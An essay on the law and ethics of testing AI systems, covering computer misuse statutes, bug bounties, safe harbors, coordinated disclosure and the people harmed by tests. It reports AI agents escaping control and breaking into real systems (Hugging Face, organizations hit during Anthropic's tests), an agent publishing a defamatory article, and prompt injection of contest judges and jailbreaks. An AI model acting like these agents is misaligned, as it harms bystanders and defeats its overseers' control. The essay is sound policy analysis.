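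The 2005 conviction of Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, shows how strict computer misuse law is. After giving money to an appeal for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami, he became worried that the website was a fake. He typed a few characters into the address bar to see whether he could reach other parts of the site. He couldn't, but the attempt set off an alarm, and a London court convicted him and fined him £400. If the site had been a fake, his check could have helped protect other donors.

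Security companies and researchers have campaigned for years for a statutory defense. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report weaknesses, provided they meet certain safeguards. Prosecutors can still charge testers until a defense becomes law, so his statement helps them even less than the American policy does.

Belgium and Portugal have put conditional protection for testers into legislation. Belgium's took effect in 2023 and is now part of a 2024 cybersecurity law. The tester must not intend to defraud or cause harm, must do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the weakness, and must report it quickly to the organization and the national cybersecurity center. The tester may not publish the weakness without the center's agreement. Cuthbert typed a few characters into an address bar, which would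 have had a decent chance of counting as proportionate, as long as he reported what he found.

Portugal added a similar provision to its cybercrime law in December 2025, with more detailed conditions. The tester may not seek payment beyond normal professional earnings, interrupt a service, change or delete data, or cause harm. The law rules out certain methods, including phishing and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). Once the flaw is fixed, the tester has ten days to delete any data obtained.

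| | Protection for good-faith testers | Can a tester rely on it in court? | Must the tester avoid harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Justice Department policy | No | Yes, to individuals and the public |
| Britain | No general defense, though ministers have discussed one | No | Harmless intentions are not a defense |
| Belgium | Statute | Yes, if the tester meets the conditions | No intent to harm, and only proportionate acts |
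| Portugal | Statute | Yes, if the tester meets the conditions | Yes |

It is unclear whether the ban on social engineering applies when AI testers tell a model a false story, as they often do to get results. Lawmakers almost certainly had human victims in mind, and a chatbot has no trust to betray. But a tester's message might pass through an AI assistant to an employee who believes the story and acts on it. The tester has then manipulated a person, perhaps without meaning to, and may have lost the protection.

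Belgium's 2024 law and Portugal's 2025 law also concern security vulnerabilities, which the European Union directive behind them defines as flaws that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits that definition well, but a biased hiring algorithm does not. HackerOne raised the same difficulty about the American policy. But a requirement to be proportionate gives a court reason to ask whether the tester could have used a copy. An AI tester who had a working copy of a contest's judge and attacked the real contest anyway would struggle to show that the attack was necessary.

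### Where a bystander can turn

Protecting a tester from prosecution does nothing for someone the test has hurt. That person usually has to look outside computer law.

| Person harmed | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Writer who loses a prize to a hidden instruction | Breach of the contest's rules | Finding out that it happened |
| Patient misled by a false health page | Negligence or fraud | Proving that the page caused an injury |
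| Programmer attacked in an AI agent's article | Defamation | Finding the agent's owner and proving fault |
| Customer whose messages a tester reads | Privacy law, or the CFAA | Showing a loss large enough to sue over |
| Person who receives an unwanted email | Probably none | US spam law covers commercial email, and a thank-you note isn't commercial |

The writer has the best claim on this list, at least in theory. The writer can complain to the organizer, who can disqualify the tester and award the prize again. Older English cases suggest that the writer may also be able to sue the tester directly. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), one yacht ran into another and sank it before a race. The House of Lords held that by entering under the club's rules, the two owners had made a contract with each other as well as with the club. The same reasoning might apply to a story contest whose rules forbid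 manipulating the judging.

The writer also wouldn't have to prove that they would certainly have won. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman reached the last 50 in a contest with 12 prizes, but the organizer failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final selection. Nobody could say whether she would have been chosen, but the Court of Appeal let her keep £100 for the lost chance. Both cases are English, so American courts need not follow them, but they show that judges have been able to handle claims by cheated contestants for more than a century without any theory about access to computers.

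A fraud claim is of limited use to the writer. A person suing for fraud normally has to show that they relied on the lie, and the tester deceived the organizer, not the other entrants. Prosecutors have more scope under the federal wire fraud law, which covers schemes that use the internet to deprive someone of money or property. Courts have interpreted the law to include trickery, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Prosecutors would have to prove an intent to defraud, and a tester's earlier written plan to hand over any prize would be good evidence against it. However, only the government can bring such a case, and it is unlikely to do so over $1,000.

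A patient who stayed at home because of a false health page would probably sue for negligence. American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate the wrong kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A tester is in a weaker position than that publisher because the tester wrote the page and knew it was false. But the patient would have to connect an injury to one of the many pages a chatbot drew on, perhaps months later, and someone who only spent an afternoon worrying would have little to claim for.

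Defamation law comes closer to what happened to Scott Shambaugh, because it protects a person's reputation. He would need to identify a false statement of fact, since insults and opinions usually don't count, and he would need to prove fault. In the United States, a private person generally has to show at least carelessness, while a public figure has to show that whoever was responsible knew the statement was false or had serious doubts. The public-figure standard could reward an owner for not watching the agent, because if nobody read the article before the agent published it, nobody knew it was false. Leaving such an agent unattended for 59 hours does look careless, so the case might depend on whether a court considers a volunteer programmer a public figure.

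### Who is responsible when nobody meant it?

The CFAA is also limited in how it applies to AI agents, because its offenses require the defendant to have acted knowingly or intentionally. An owner who tells an agent to break into a website meets that requirement. An owner who only tells it to be helpful probably doesn't if the agent breaks in without the owner's knowledge, even though the site's operators have the same repairs to make in both cases.

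California took a different legal approach on November 16, 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law of public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share, so the state does not have to find one victim with a large enough loss.

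OpenAI has yet to answer the complaint's allegations at trial. Bonta alleges that the company knew its experimental models could hack and behaved unpredictably, and that it removed protections while testing them. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. On this account, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A bystander to a much smaller test might object to spillover in almost the same terms.

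OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. His first point may well be true, but a danger that the whole industry knows about is also easier to foresee. The reports and stronger safeguards matter more to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI was careless before July.

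The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is right, some people may have cleaned up after an undisclosed incident without knowing its cause, and so been unable to sue anyone.

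California is asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the state also alleges that the company misled the public, and if a court counted each person misled as a violation, the total could be enormous. The penalties would go to public funds. The complaint also seeks restitution of money improperly obtained, but a volunteer who spent his evenings deleting pages paid OpenAI nothing it could return. The most useful remedy for bystanders would be the court order Bonta wants, which would require OpenAI to change how it tests.

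Four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. California requires private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, to have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. The groups want the court to stop the companies' conduct and are not asking for damages, so anyone harmed by the false police report would have to bring their own case to seek compensation.

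## Does the company's permission settle the matter, and who must be told of a flaw?

A company's permission removes most of the legal risk of testing its AI system but does much less for other people the test affects. The company can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't waive complaints on behalf of its customers, employees or software suppliers. These people are also often the last to hear about a flaw that puts them at risk.

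### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. Some companies instead run a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts the same kind of report but pays nothing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 40% ran bounties and 16% ran unpaid programs, while 36% gave outsiders no way to report a flaw.

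Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid program in May and now directs all reports to its bounty on HackerOne. Under the rules that Anthropic published on May 7, a test goes roughly like this:

1. The tester checks what the bounty covers. Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but not for jailbreaks or harmful answers, which it asks people to report by email.
2. The tester uses a HackerOne email address for any account they create and labels their traffic with their HackerOne name.
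3. While testing, they go only as far as they must to prove that the flaw exists. They may not attack anyone else's account, trick Anthropic's staff, disrupt the service or keep any data they find.
4. They send a report detailed enough for Anthropic to reproduce the flaw, and mention any data they came across by accident. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days.
5. If the flaw is real, Anthropic fixes it as far as it can and pays whoever reported it first. The tester says nothing to anyone else until Anthropic agrees in writing.

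In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over the research, which is known as a safe harbor. Anthropic alone decides whether a tester made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, so a tester who reads a rule differently has nobody else to appeal to. Many policies lack a safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in only 18% of the others.

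Anthropic's rules do protect bystanders during the test. They prohibit testers from compromising the privacy or security of "our customers, employees, or other users" and from using data that a flaw exposes. Other companies also consider their users' data when they decide which flaws to accept. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, nine companies listed access to data as a flaw worth reporting, and none excluded it.

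However, the common requirement to demonstrate a flaw's impact works against bystanders. Piao and colleagues report that eight companies would, in effect, reject a report without enough demonstrated impact, and Anthropic requires a working proof. A tester who has to show that a flaw can harm another user has a reason to try it on one. Testers can usually avoid this by opening two accounts and attacking their own, as the researchers did in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*. A company that wants proof of harm should tell testers to do that.

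Only three of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them as security flaws. Google explained that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That describes the test fairly but understates the danger, since someone else may later use the same wording to get help with a crime. Some companies have separate programs for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only bounty for attacks on its models' safeguards, which the company kept small so that it could answer reports quickly.

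### What testers asked for, and what they got

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer safe harbor for good-faith safety research by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualified, so that companies wouldn't favor researchers who were unlikely to criticize them.

In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it treats good-faith research on its AI systems as authorized and agrees not to sue. It also waives, to a limited extent, any terms of service that would restrict the research. If somebody else sues the tester, the company will, at the tester's request, make it known that the research was in good faith, provided it has the information to do so.

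HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* counts research as good-faith if the tester is looking into a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", works in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. The phrase "unintended outcome" makes the definition broader than the Justice Department's charging policy, since it plausibly covers a chatbot that gives women worse career advice. The waiver should also stop a company from suspending an account for breaking the waived terms. But the statement doesn't mention accounts, and nobody independent decides who qualifies, so Longpre and colleagues got only part of what they wanted.

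As written, the part about avoiding harm protects bystanders well. Like the similar wording in the Justice Department's policy, it should exclude a tester who competes for the prize in the story contest. But only the company can withdraw the tester's protection. If the company likes the results, it may overlook the writer who lost $1,000, and the writer can't enforce a promise made to someone else. Most of HackerOne's examples of bad faith are also things that would annoy a company, such as demanding payment before revealing a flaw or copying the system to build a rival product.

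Under the statement's own terms, a company that adopts it is also "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems", and other companies are free to ignore its promise. This affects many AI products, because companies often build an assistant on a model that belongs to someone else. A shop can allow people to attack its shopping assistant, but each message they type also goes to the underlying model, whose owner may forbid such tests. The organizer of the story contest has the same problem, and can invite a tester to submit a marked entry but can't waive the rules of the company that trained the judge.

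### Whose complaint is it?

The same reasoning applies to people. A company that invites a tester to crash its server has no grounds to object when the tester does so, but a customer who loses work in the crash still has grounds to object.

A company has some authority to let testers near other people's data. Companies make decisions about such data all the time. An employer lets a payroll firm see everyone's salary without asking each employee, and a bank lets auditors look through customers' accounts. Most people accept this as part of having a job or a bank account, and they benefit when an honest tester finds a flaw before a thief does.

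An employer's authority to let others see its employees' records has limits. A payroll firm has a contract, a duty of confidentiality and a reason to open the file, whereas a bounty program may be open to nearly anyone, and the company may not know who is testing until a report arrives. The employer also can't authorize more access than a legitimate purpose requires. If a tester reads an employee's disciplinary record out of curiosity, the employer can decide not to sue, but it can't forgive the tester on the employee's behalf.

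A supplier can also have its own complaints about a test. If a company runs a supplier's program on its own machines, it can probably let a tester attack that copy, depending on the license. If the supplier runs the program for hundreds of customers, one customer can't give permission for a test that might expose the others.

Even when everyone involved in a test has given permission, people outside it may be unprotected. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, the connection was live, and the model treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic and its partner had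 agreed to the test, but the organizations that the model broke into did not know about it.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the US government's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software from other companies, not through Anthropic's model. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

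*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and that it had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The test was part of Anthropic's program that rewards researchers for finding flaws, but the company accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

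According to Chowdhary, Cathedral says in its defense that it kept access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with usual practice in security research. Cathedral could add that it found a real problem. A criminal who found the same way in would have taken the salary records and told nobody, so Anthropic's employees may well be safer because of the test. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Anthropic had no evidence that anybody else had exploited the flaws. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that monitoring had caught some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported anything, and that Anthropic cut off its access that day.

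Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-driven security, and breaking into a famous AI laboratory is excellent advertising. Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*) and would not have wanted investors to think its systems were easy to enter. Nobody has published the complete record that would show how much Cathedral's agents read or how much Cathedral reported.

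The dispute about the rules leaves out most of the people affected. Even if Cathedral followed every rule, an employee's salary was exposed to strangers without the employee's consent. Anthropic has a better complaint if Cathedral broke the rules, but the employee's position is the same. The software suppliers' position is harder to assess because neither company has publicly named them. Anthropic's bounty covers its own systems, so a tester attacking a supplier's shared service would have needed the supplier's permission too.

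The "absolute minimum" standard also suits the tester better than the employee. It allows the least access that will prove the flaw, which can include reading somebody's actual salary. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by adding an invented employee to its personnel records and publishing the name in the bounty rules. A tester who reported that employee's salary would have proved the flaw without reading a real person's. This would work even on a supplier's software, because the company controls which records it puts there. An AI agent looking for the invented employee may still open real files on the way, so its owner would need to restrict and log what it reads.

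Anthropic's charge that Cathedral didn't report everything matters to bystanders because Anthropic can tell employees that a stranger has read their messages only if it knows which messages the stranger read. Its own monitoring caught only some of the activity, so it depended on Cathedral for at least some of that information. If the charge is true, Cathedral made it harder for Anthropic to work out whom to tell.

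### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a flaw. The tester tells the company privately, and they agree on a date for going public. The company fixes the flaw and users install the fix before the tester publishes the details, so that attackers don't learn about the flaw while users are still exposed. Agreeing on a date, with 90 days as a common limit, also keeps the company from putting off the repair indefinitely.

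When several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator can tell all of them at once and arrange a common date. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, but its bounty rules set no date after which they may publish without its consent. A company that acts in good faith will agree to a reasonable date, but if a company refuses, the tester must either keep quiet or give up the safe harbor, and the users who are still at risk have no say in that choice.

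### Why AI flaws are harder to disclose

The most basic difficulty is that companies and testers disagree about what a flaw is. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a broad definition, which *FLARE-AI* builds on. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviors that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a chatbot that makes up medical facts has a flaw. But Piao and colleagues found seven mentions of made-up answers in companies' policies, and only one of the seven treated them as eligible. A tester who finds this problem may have nobody to report it to.

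The same flaw can also affect many companies' models, because they learn from similar data in similar ways. The *FLARE-AI* team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The tester therefore has to contact each company, and each has its own form. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a research organization, has 53. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know the forms existed.

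Telling more companies makes a leak more likely, though. Suppose a flaw affects ten companies, and each has an independent 3% chance of leaking the report before there is a fix. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The tester may still be right to tell all ten, since a company can't protect its users from a flaw it doesn't know about. But the risk of a leak is a reason to give each company only what it needs to check its own model, and to agree on a short deadline.

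Matthews reports a case involving a shared standard rather than a shared model. Researchers at a company called Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. They worked in controlled experiments and did not report any breach of Anthropic's own systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had publicly identified, but not yet for many of those they had reported privately. The fixes may have led to the publicity rather than the other way around, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

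Many AI flaws can't be fixed by rewriting code, as an ordinary bug usually can, because no single line of code produces the behavior. Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI has said that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". A company can train the model to refuse one wording of a request and then find that a slightly different one works. Testers usually agree to stay silent until the repair is ready, but this makes little sense if no repair is coming. A disclosure deadline is still useful, because it gives the company time to add a filter, limit what the AI can do or warn users.

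Finally, the report itself can be dangerous. With most software, an attacker needs skill to turn a description of a bug into a working program. But a jailbreak is text, so anyone who reads it can copy it. In the worst cases, the evidence is illegal. *FLARE-AI* gives the example of an image generator that produces sexual images of children, where even keeping or submitting a sample may be a crime. Its reporting form screens for such material at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

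*FLARE-AI*'s form also makes it easier to report a flaw to many recipients. The tester writes one report, the system suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should get it, and the tester chooses among them. The system doesn't keep a copy unless the tester wants it to send the report. A central store of reports would be an obvious target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

### Letting auditors look

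Answering some questions about a flaw requires more access than any outside tester has. A tester usually can't see how many users received a dangerous answer or whether the company ignored earlier reports, but an auditor might. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarizes *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework published in January 2026 by AVERI, a new organization led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

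Such access would let evaluators test a model without telling the public, or even the company, exactly how. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, staff at Google DeepMind wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This could suit attacks whose wording is dangerous, since fewer people would see that wording. But it doesn't help someone who has found a flaw in a company's live product and has no contract with the company.

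An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. Auditors will check whether a company complies with the law. The public can learn from a summary that a company handles reports badly, but a particular employee won't learn from it that someone has read their messages. It would help if auditors also checked a sample of incidents to see whether the company had told the people affected.

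### Who should be told, when and in how much detail?

The amount of detail people need depends on what they can do with it. A programmer who has to repair a flaw needs to be able to reproduce it. A customer who has to change a password doesn't. A sensible order for most flaws would be something like this:

| Who | When | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | At once | How to reproduce the flaw, and all the data belonging to other people that the test reached |
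| The supplier whose software has the flaw | At once, directly or through the provider | How to reproduce the flaw, but nobody's private data |
| Other providers whose systems probably share it | As soon as there is some evidence that they do | Enough to check their own systems |
| People whose data the tester saw, or who lost something | Within days, unless that would expose others | What happened, what they can do about it and whom to contact |
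| People who are still at risk | As soon as they can do something useful | How to protect themselves |
| The public | After the fix, or when the deadline passes | What went wrong and whom it affected, and the exact wording of an attack only if others need it to check the fix |

If the flaw is in a supplier's software, it isn't clear whether the tester may tell the supplier. Anthropic's rules let researchers report similar flaws in other organizations' services, but they also forbid telling a third party about the flaw without written confirmation. The tester can ask Anthropic to pass the report on, which it reserves the right to do, or to let the tester contact the supplier. A tester who gets no answer within a few days has a good reason to go to a coordinator.

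When the tester is a large company, it may have to do all of this itself. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic found three in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, and that it contacted the victims. Sophos praises Anthropic for auditing itself, which seems fair. But the earliest break-in was in April, and Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI's announcement in July, so the first organization may have waited about three months to hear about the break-in.

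### Publish now or wait?

Early publication warns everybody, including people who would use the flaw to do harm. The choice depends largely on whether they know about it already, as some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a flaw in an AI assistant lets attackers steal messages:

- If attackers already know about the flaw, they harm ten people a day. If they don't, they harm nobody until somebody publishes it.
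- If the tester says nothing in public, the company takes 90 days to fix it.
- If the tester publishes everything, more attackers join in and would harm 20 people a day. But half the potential victims protect themselves by switching the assistant off, which leaves ten a day. The embarrassed company finishes the fix in 30 days, so about 300 people are harmed.
- If the tester or company instead warns users to switch the assistant off and doesn't explain the flaw, half of them do. No new attackers join in, and the fix still takes 90 days.

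If p is the chance that attackers already know about the flaw, waiting harms an expected 900p people, a warning without details harms 450p, and publishing everything harms 300 regardless of p.

| Chance that attackers already know | Wait for the fix | Publish everything | Warn without details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 300 | 45 |
| 50% | 450 | 300 | 225 |
| 90% | 810 | 300 | 405 |

Full publication is better than waiting once p is above one third. People argue so fiercely about disclosure because the tester and the company can both be reasonable and still disagree about p. The company may also prefer a low estimate, since publication would embarrass it.

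The warning does better than waiting in every row, and better than full publication until p passes two thirds. However, the figures don't account for the risk that a clever attacker may work out the flaw from the warning, especially if it names the feature to switch off. This risk is serious with AI because trying a thousand prompts takes little effort. A warning is also useless if people have nothing to switch off, as when a company uses the assistant to read their job applications.

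The calculation also assumes that a fix is coming. If it isn't, the harm continues while the tester waits, and attackers become more likely to find the flaw each month. The tester then has a strong case for describing the weakness publicly so that people can decide how far to trust the product. Whether to publish the exact wording of the attack is a separate question, and that wording adds nothing for most readers.

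Companies don't always act on private reports. Piao and colleagues describe researchers who told several companies about a weakness in their language software and got little response. Most of the companies hadn't fixed it at the time. A tester who knows of such cases will reasonably want a deadline for the company to act.

### Why are bystanders so seldom told?

Part of the reason is that the tester often doesn't know who the bystanders are and shouldn't try to find out. A tester who has proved they can reach a company's salary records would have to read the names to write to the employees, and the bounty rules rightly require them to stop before that. The company already has the names, so it should write to the employees.

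The rules of Anthropic's bounty also discourage testers from telling the people affected. A tester who has seen someone's data by accident must tell Anthropic, and must not tell anyone else about the flaw, including the person whose data it was, until Anthropic agrees. The rules don't promise that Anthropic will tell that person. Yildirim, Tangermann and Chowdhary all describe what Anthropic said in public about Cathedral's intrusion, but none of them mentions whether it also notified the employees directly. Anthropic may well have done so, since a company can easily write to its own staff. People who had received a job offer, or whose words were in a meeting transcript, would have been easier to forget.

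Disclosure practice also developed around people who can repair software. *FLARE-AI* drew on consultations with 49 experts, most of whom worked for developers, universities, or organizations that receive and manage reports. They were sensible people to consult about a form that programmers will use. But bystanders usually can't repair anything, so a system built to get flaws repaired has no obvious reason to include them.

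Every US state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, but many of the laws cover only particular kinds of information, such as Social Security and bank account numbers. A salary or an unkind message about a colleague often won't count. European law is broader and requires a company to tell people when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Companies can argue, often correctly, that an honest tester who deletes the data creates no such risk.

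A company can reasonably choose not to notify people when a test exposes only trivial information about them. If a tester saw a customer's business email address for two seconds, a notice would probably worry the customer more than the test did, and people who get a dozen such notices stop reading them. A company might also run fewer tests if each one meant writing to thousands of people. These reasons don't apply when a tester has read something private, when somebody has lost money, or when a person could still protect themselves, and silence in those cases mainly protects the company from embarrassment.

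AI companies could do this better than most, because they keep records of what their systems told people. After Osmanovic Thunström's team revealed that bixonimania was invented, the chatbots' providers could in principle have searched for conversations mentioning it and added corrections. The search would have been easy because the word hardly existed outside the hoax. Some users would dislike a company searching their medical questions, but an automatic search for one made-up word is a small intrusion, and no employee would have to read the conversations.

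The writer in tenth place also depends on someone else to speak up. The tester knows about the hidden instruction from the start, and the organizer knows once the tester tells them. If the tester tells only the company that trained the judge, the company can improve its model, but the writer will still think that ten people wrote better stories.

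## Which rules should people follow when they experiment in public on their own?

Hobbyists, freelance journalists and small groups of friends who test AI without an ethics board or contract could borrow rules from at least five sources: universities, security researchers, the press, the online community where the test takes place, and the company that provides the AI.

### Five sources of rules

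| Source | Whom it mainly protects | Whom it tends to miss | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic ethics review | People the researcher studies | People harmed as a side effect, such as a rival contestant | Universities, funders and journals |
| Security researchers' customs | The owner and users of the flawed system | People outside that system | Companies that pay bounties, and other researchers' opinion |
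| The press's rules on deception | People a journalist deceives or exposes | Strangers who lose out but aren't in the story | A regulator, if the publisher has signed up |
| The rules of the community | Volunteers and their shared work | Anyone outside the community | Moderators and maintainers, who can block people |
| The provider's terms of service | The company and, in part, its customers | Nearly everyone else | The company, by suspending accounts or suing |

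Sending every plan to an academic ethics board would give each one a second reader, but it is unclear who would read them all, especially now that the US office overseeing these boards has lost most of its staff. A hobbyist can still get a second reader by showing the plan to somebody who has no stake in it. The best reader is probably someone like the people the experiment might harm. For example, a short-story writer would spot the risk to the writer in tenth place faster than another programmer would.

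Under security researchers' customs, a tester stops once they have proved the flaw. This works well for a chatbot that leaks data, but it is less helpful to someone planting a false web page, who breaks into nothing and has no obvious point at which to stop. A company can refuse to pay a tester who ignores the customs, but this won't deter a hobbyist who never wanted a bounty.

Reporters sometimes deceive people to get a story. *The Code in full*, by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, limits when they may do so at British publishers that have signed a contract with the regulator IPSO. Under Clause 10, misrepresentation "can generally be justified only in the public interest", and then only if there is no other way to get the material.

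The committee's guide to the code, *The Editors’ Codebook* (2026), lists questions for editors to answer before they use deception. They need credible evidence that they will find something of public interest, and the deception has to be in proportion to it. They also have to record how they decided. They can't deceive people just in the hope of finding something, and a good result can't justify the deception afterwards.

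Two press rulings depended on what evidence the newspaper had before it used deception. The Sun sent an undercover reporter to a training day at a charity call center after the death of an elderly woman who had received a great many appeals. The reporter found nothing illegal, but IPSO accepted the deception because the paper had good reason to investigate. *Local newspaper's undercover probe was in the public interest but still wrong* (Turvill, 2013) describes a Kent paper that found a story of public interest, about a doctor's receptionist who was selling to patients. IPSO's predecessor ruled against the paper because it had no evidence of wrongdoing beforehand. By this standard, someone who hides instructions in entries to ten contests just to see what happens is in the wrong even if all ten AI judges follow them.

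The press code has its own blind spot. The Sun's reporter took a place on a training day that a real job applicant may have wanted, and none of the listed questions directly concerns such a person. But the code is stricter about readers. Its accuracy clause has no public-interest exception, so a newspaper that printed a made-up ranking like Germain's to fool chatbots could be in trouble however good its reasons. (Germain works for the BBC, which IPSO doesn't regulate, and he used his personal site.)

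### When the test lands in a community

Some communities have written rules for this situation. Wikipedia's "What Wikipedia is not" policy has a section headed "Wikipedia is not a laboratory", which bans research that disrupts the community or harms articles, "even temporarily". Researchers whose plans could be controversial, such as those that involve changing articles or contacting a very large number of editors, should open a public discussion first. Those who break the rule can lose the right to edit.

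The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* cover the kind of experiment the Minnesota researchers ran on Linux maintainers. Anyone may study the public code and mailing lists, but experiments on developers need each developer's explicit agreement. Under the guidelines, developers' consent to receive patches sent in good faith doesn't extend to deliberately flawed ones. The guidelines also discourage surveys, because developers already get too much email and gain nothing from answering.

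Many open-source projects now also have rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli examined 281 of these policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code, while only 14.9% forbid it. However, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, which would rule out an unattended agent like MJ Rathbun even at projects that welcome AI. Some policies address agents directly. For example, llama.cpp's file contains an instruction for any autonomous agent that reads it to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. This is a considerate use of prompt injection, as the term is defined here.

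These rules are easy to break by accident because they differ so much. Some projects want a particular tag on AI-assisted code, while others forbid a similar tag that coding agents add by default. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 stand-alone policy files and found that 84 dated from 2026 and half had changed since their creation. They found policies at only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, so a tester will often find no written rule, but that doesn't mean the project permits the test.

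Communities can enforce their rules quickly, but only against an account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that began writing Wikipedia articles in March 2026. When volunteers flagged its work, it admitted to being an AI and added a notice to its user page. An editor blocked it anyway, since the rules already prohibited AI from writing new articles from scratch. The agent later volunteered the name of its supposed operator. That didn't settle who was responsible, because editors couldn't be sure the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities.

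Two weeks after the block, Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written text in all articles. The ban has two exceptions, for copyediting one's own writing and for help with translation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

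The provider's terms are the easiest rules to find, but they are a poor guide on their own. They can forbid a harmless test at home, and they don't protect a contestant who has never used the product. The company enforcing them may also have something to hide. Goldman recounts in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI described the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking". The newspaper's lawyer replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

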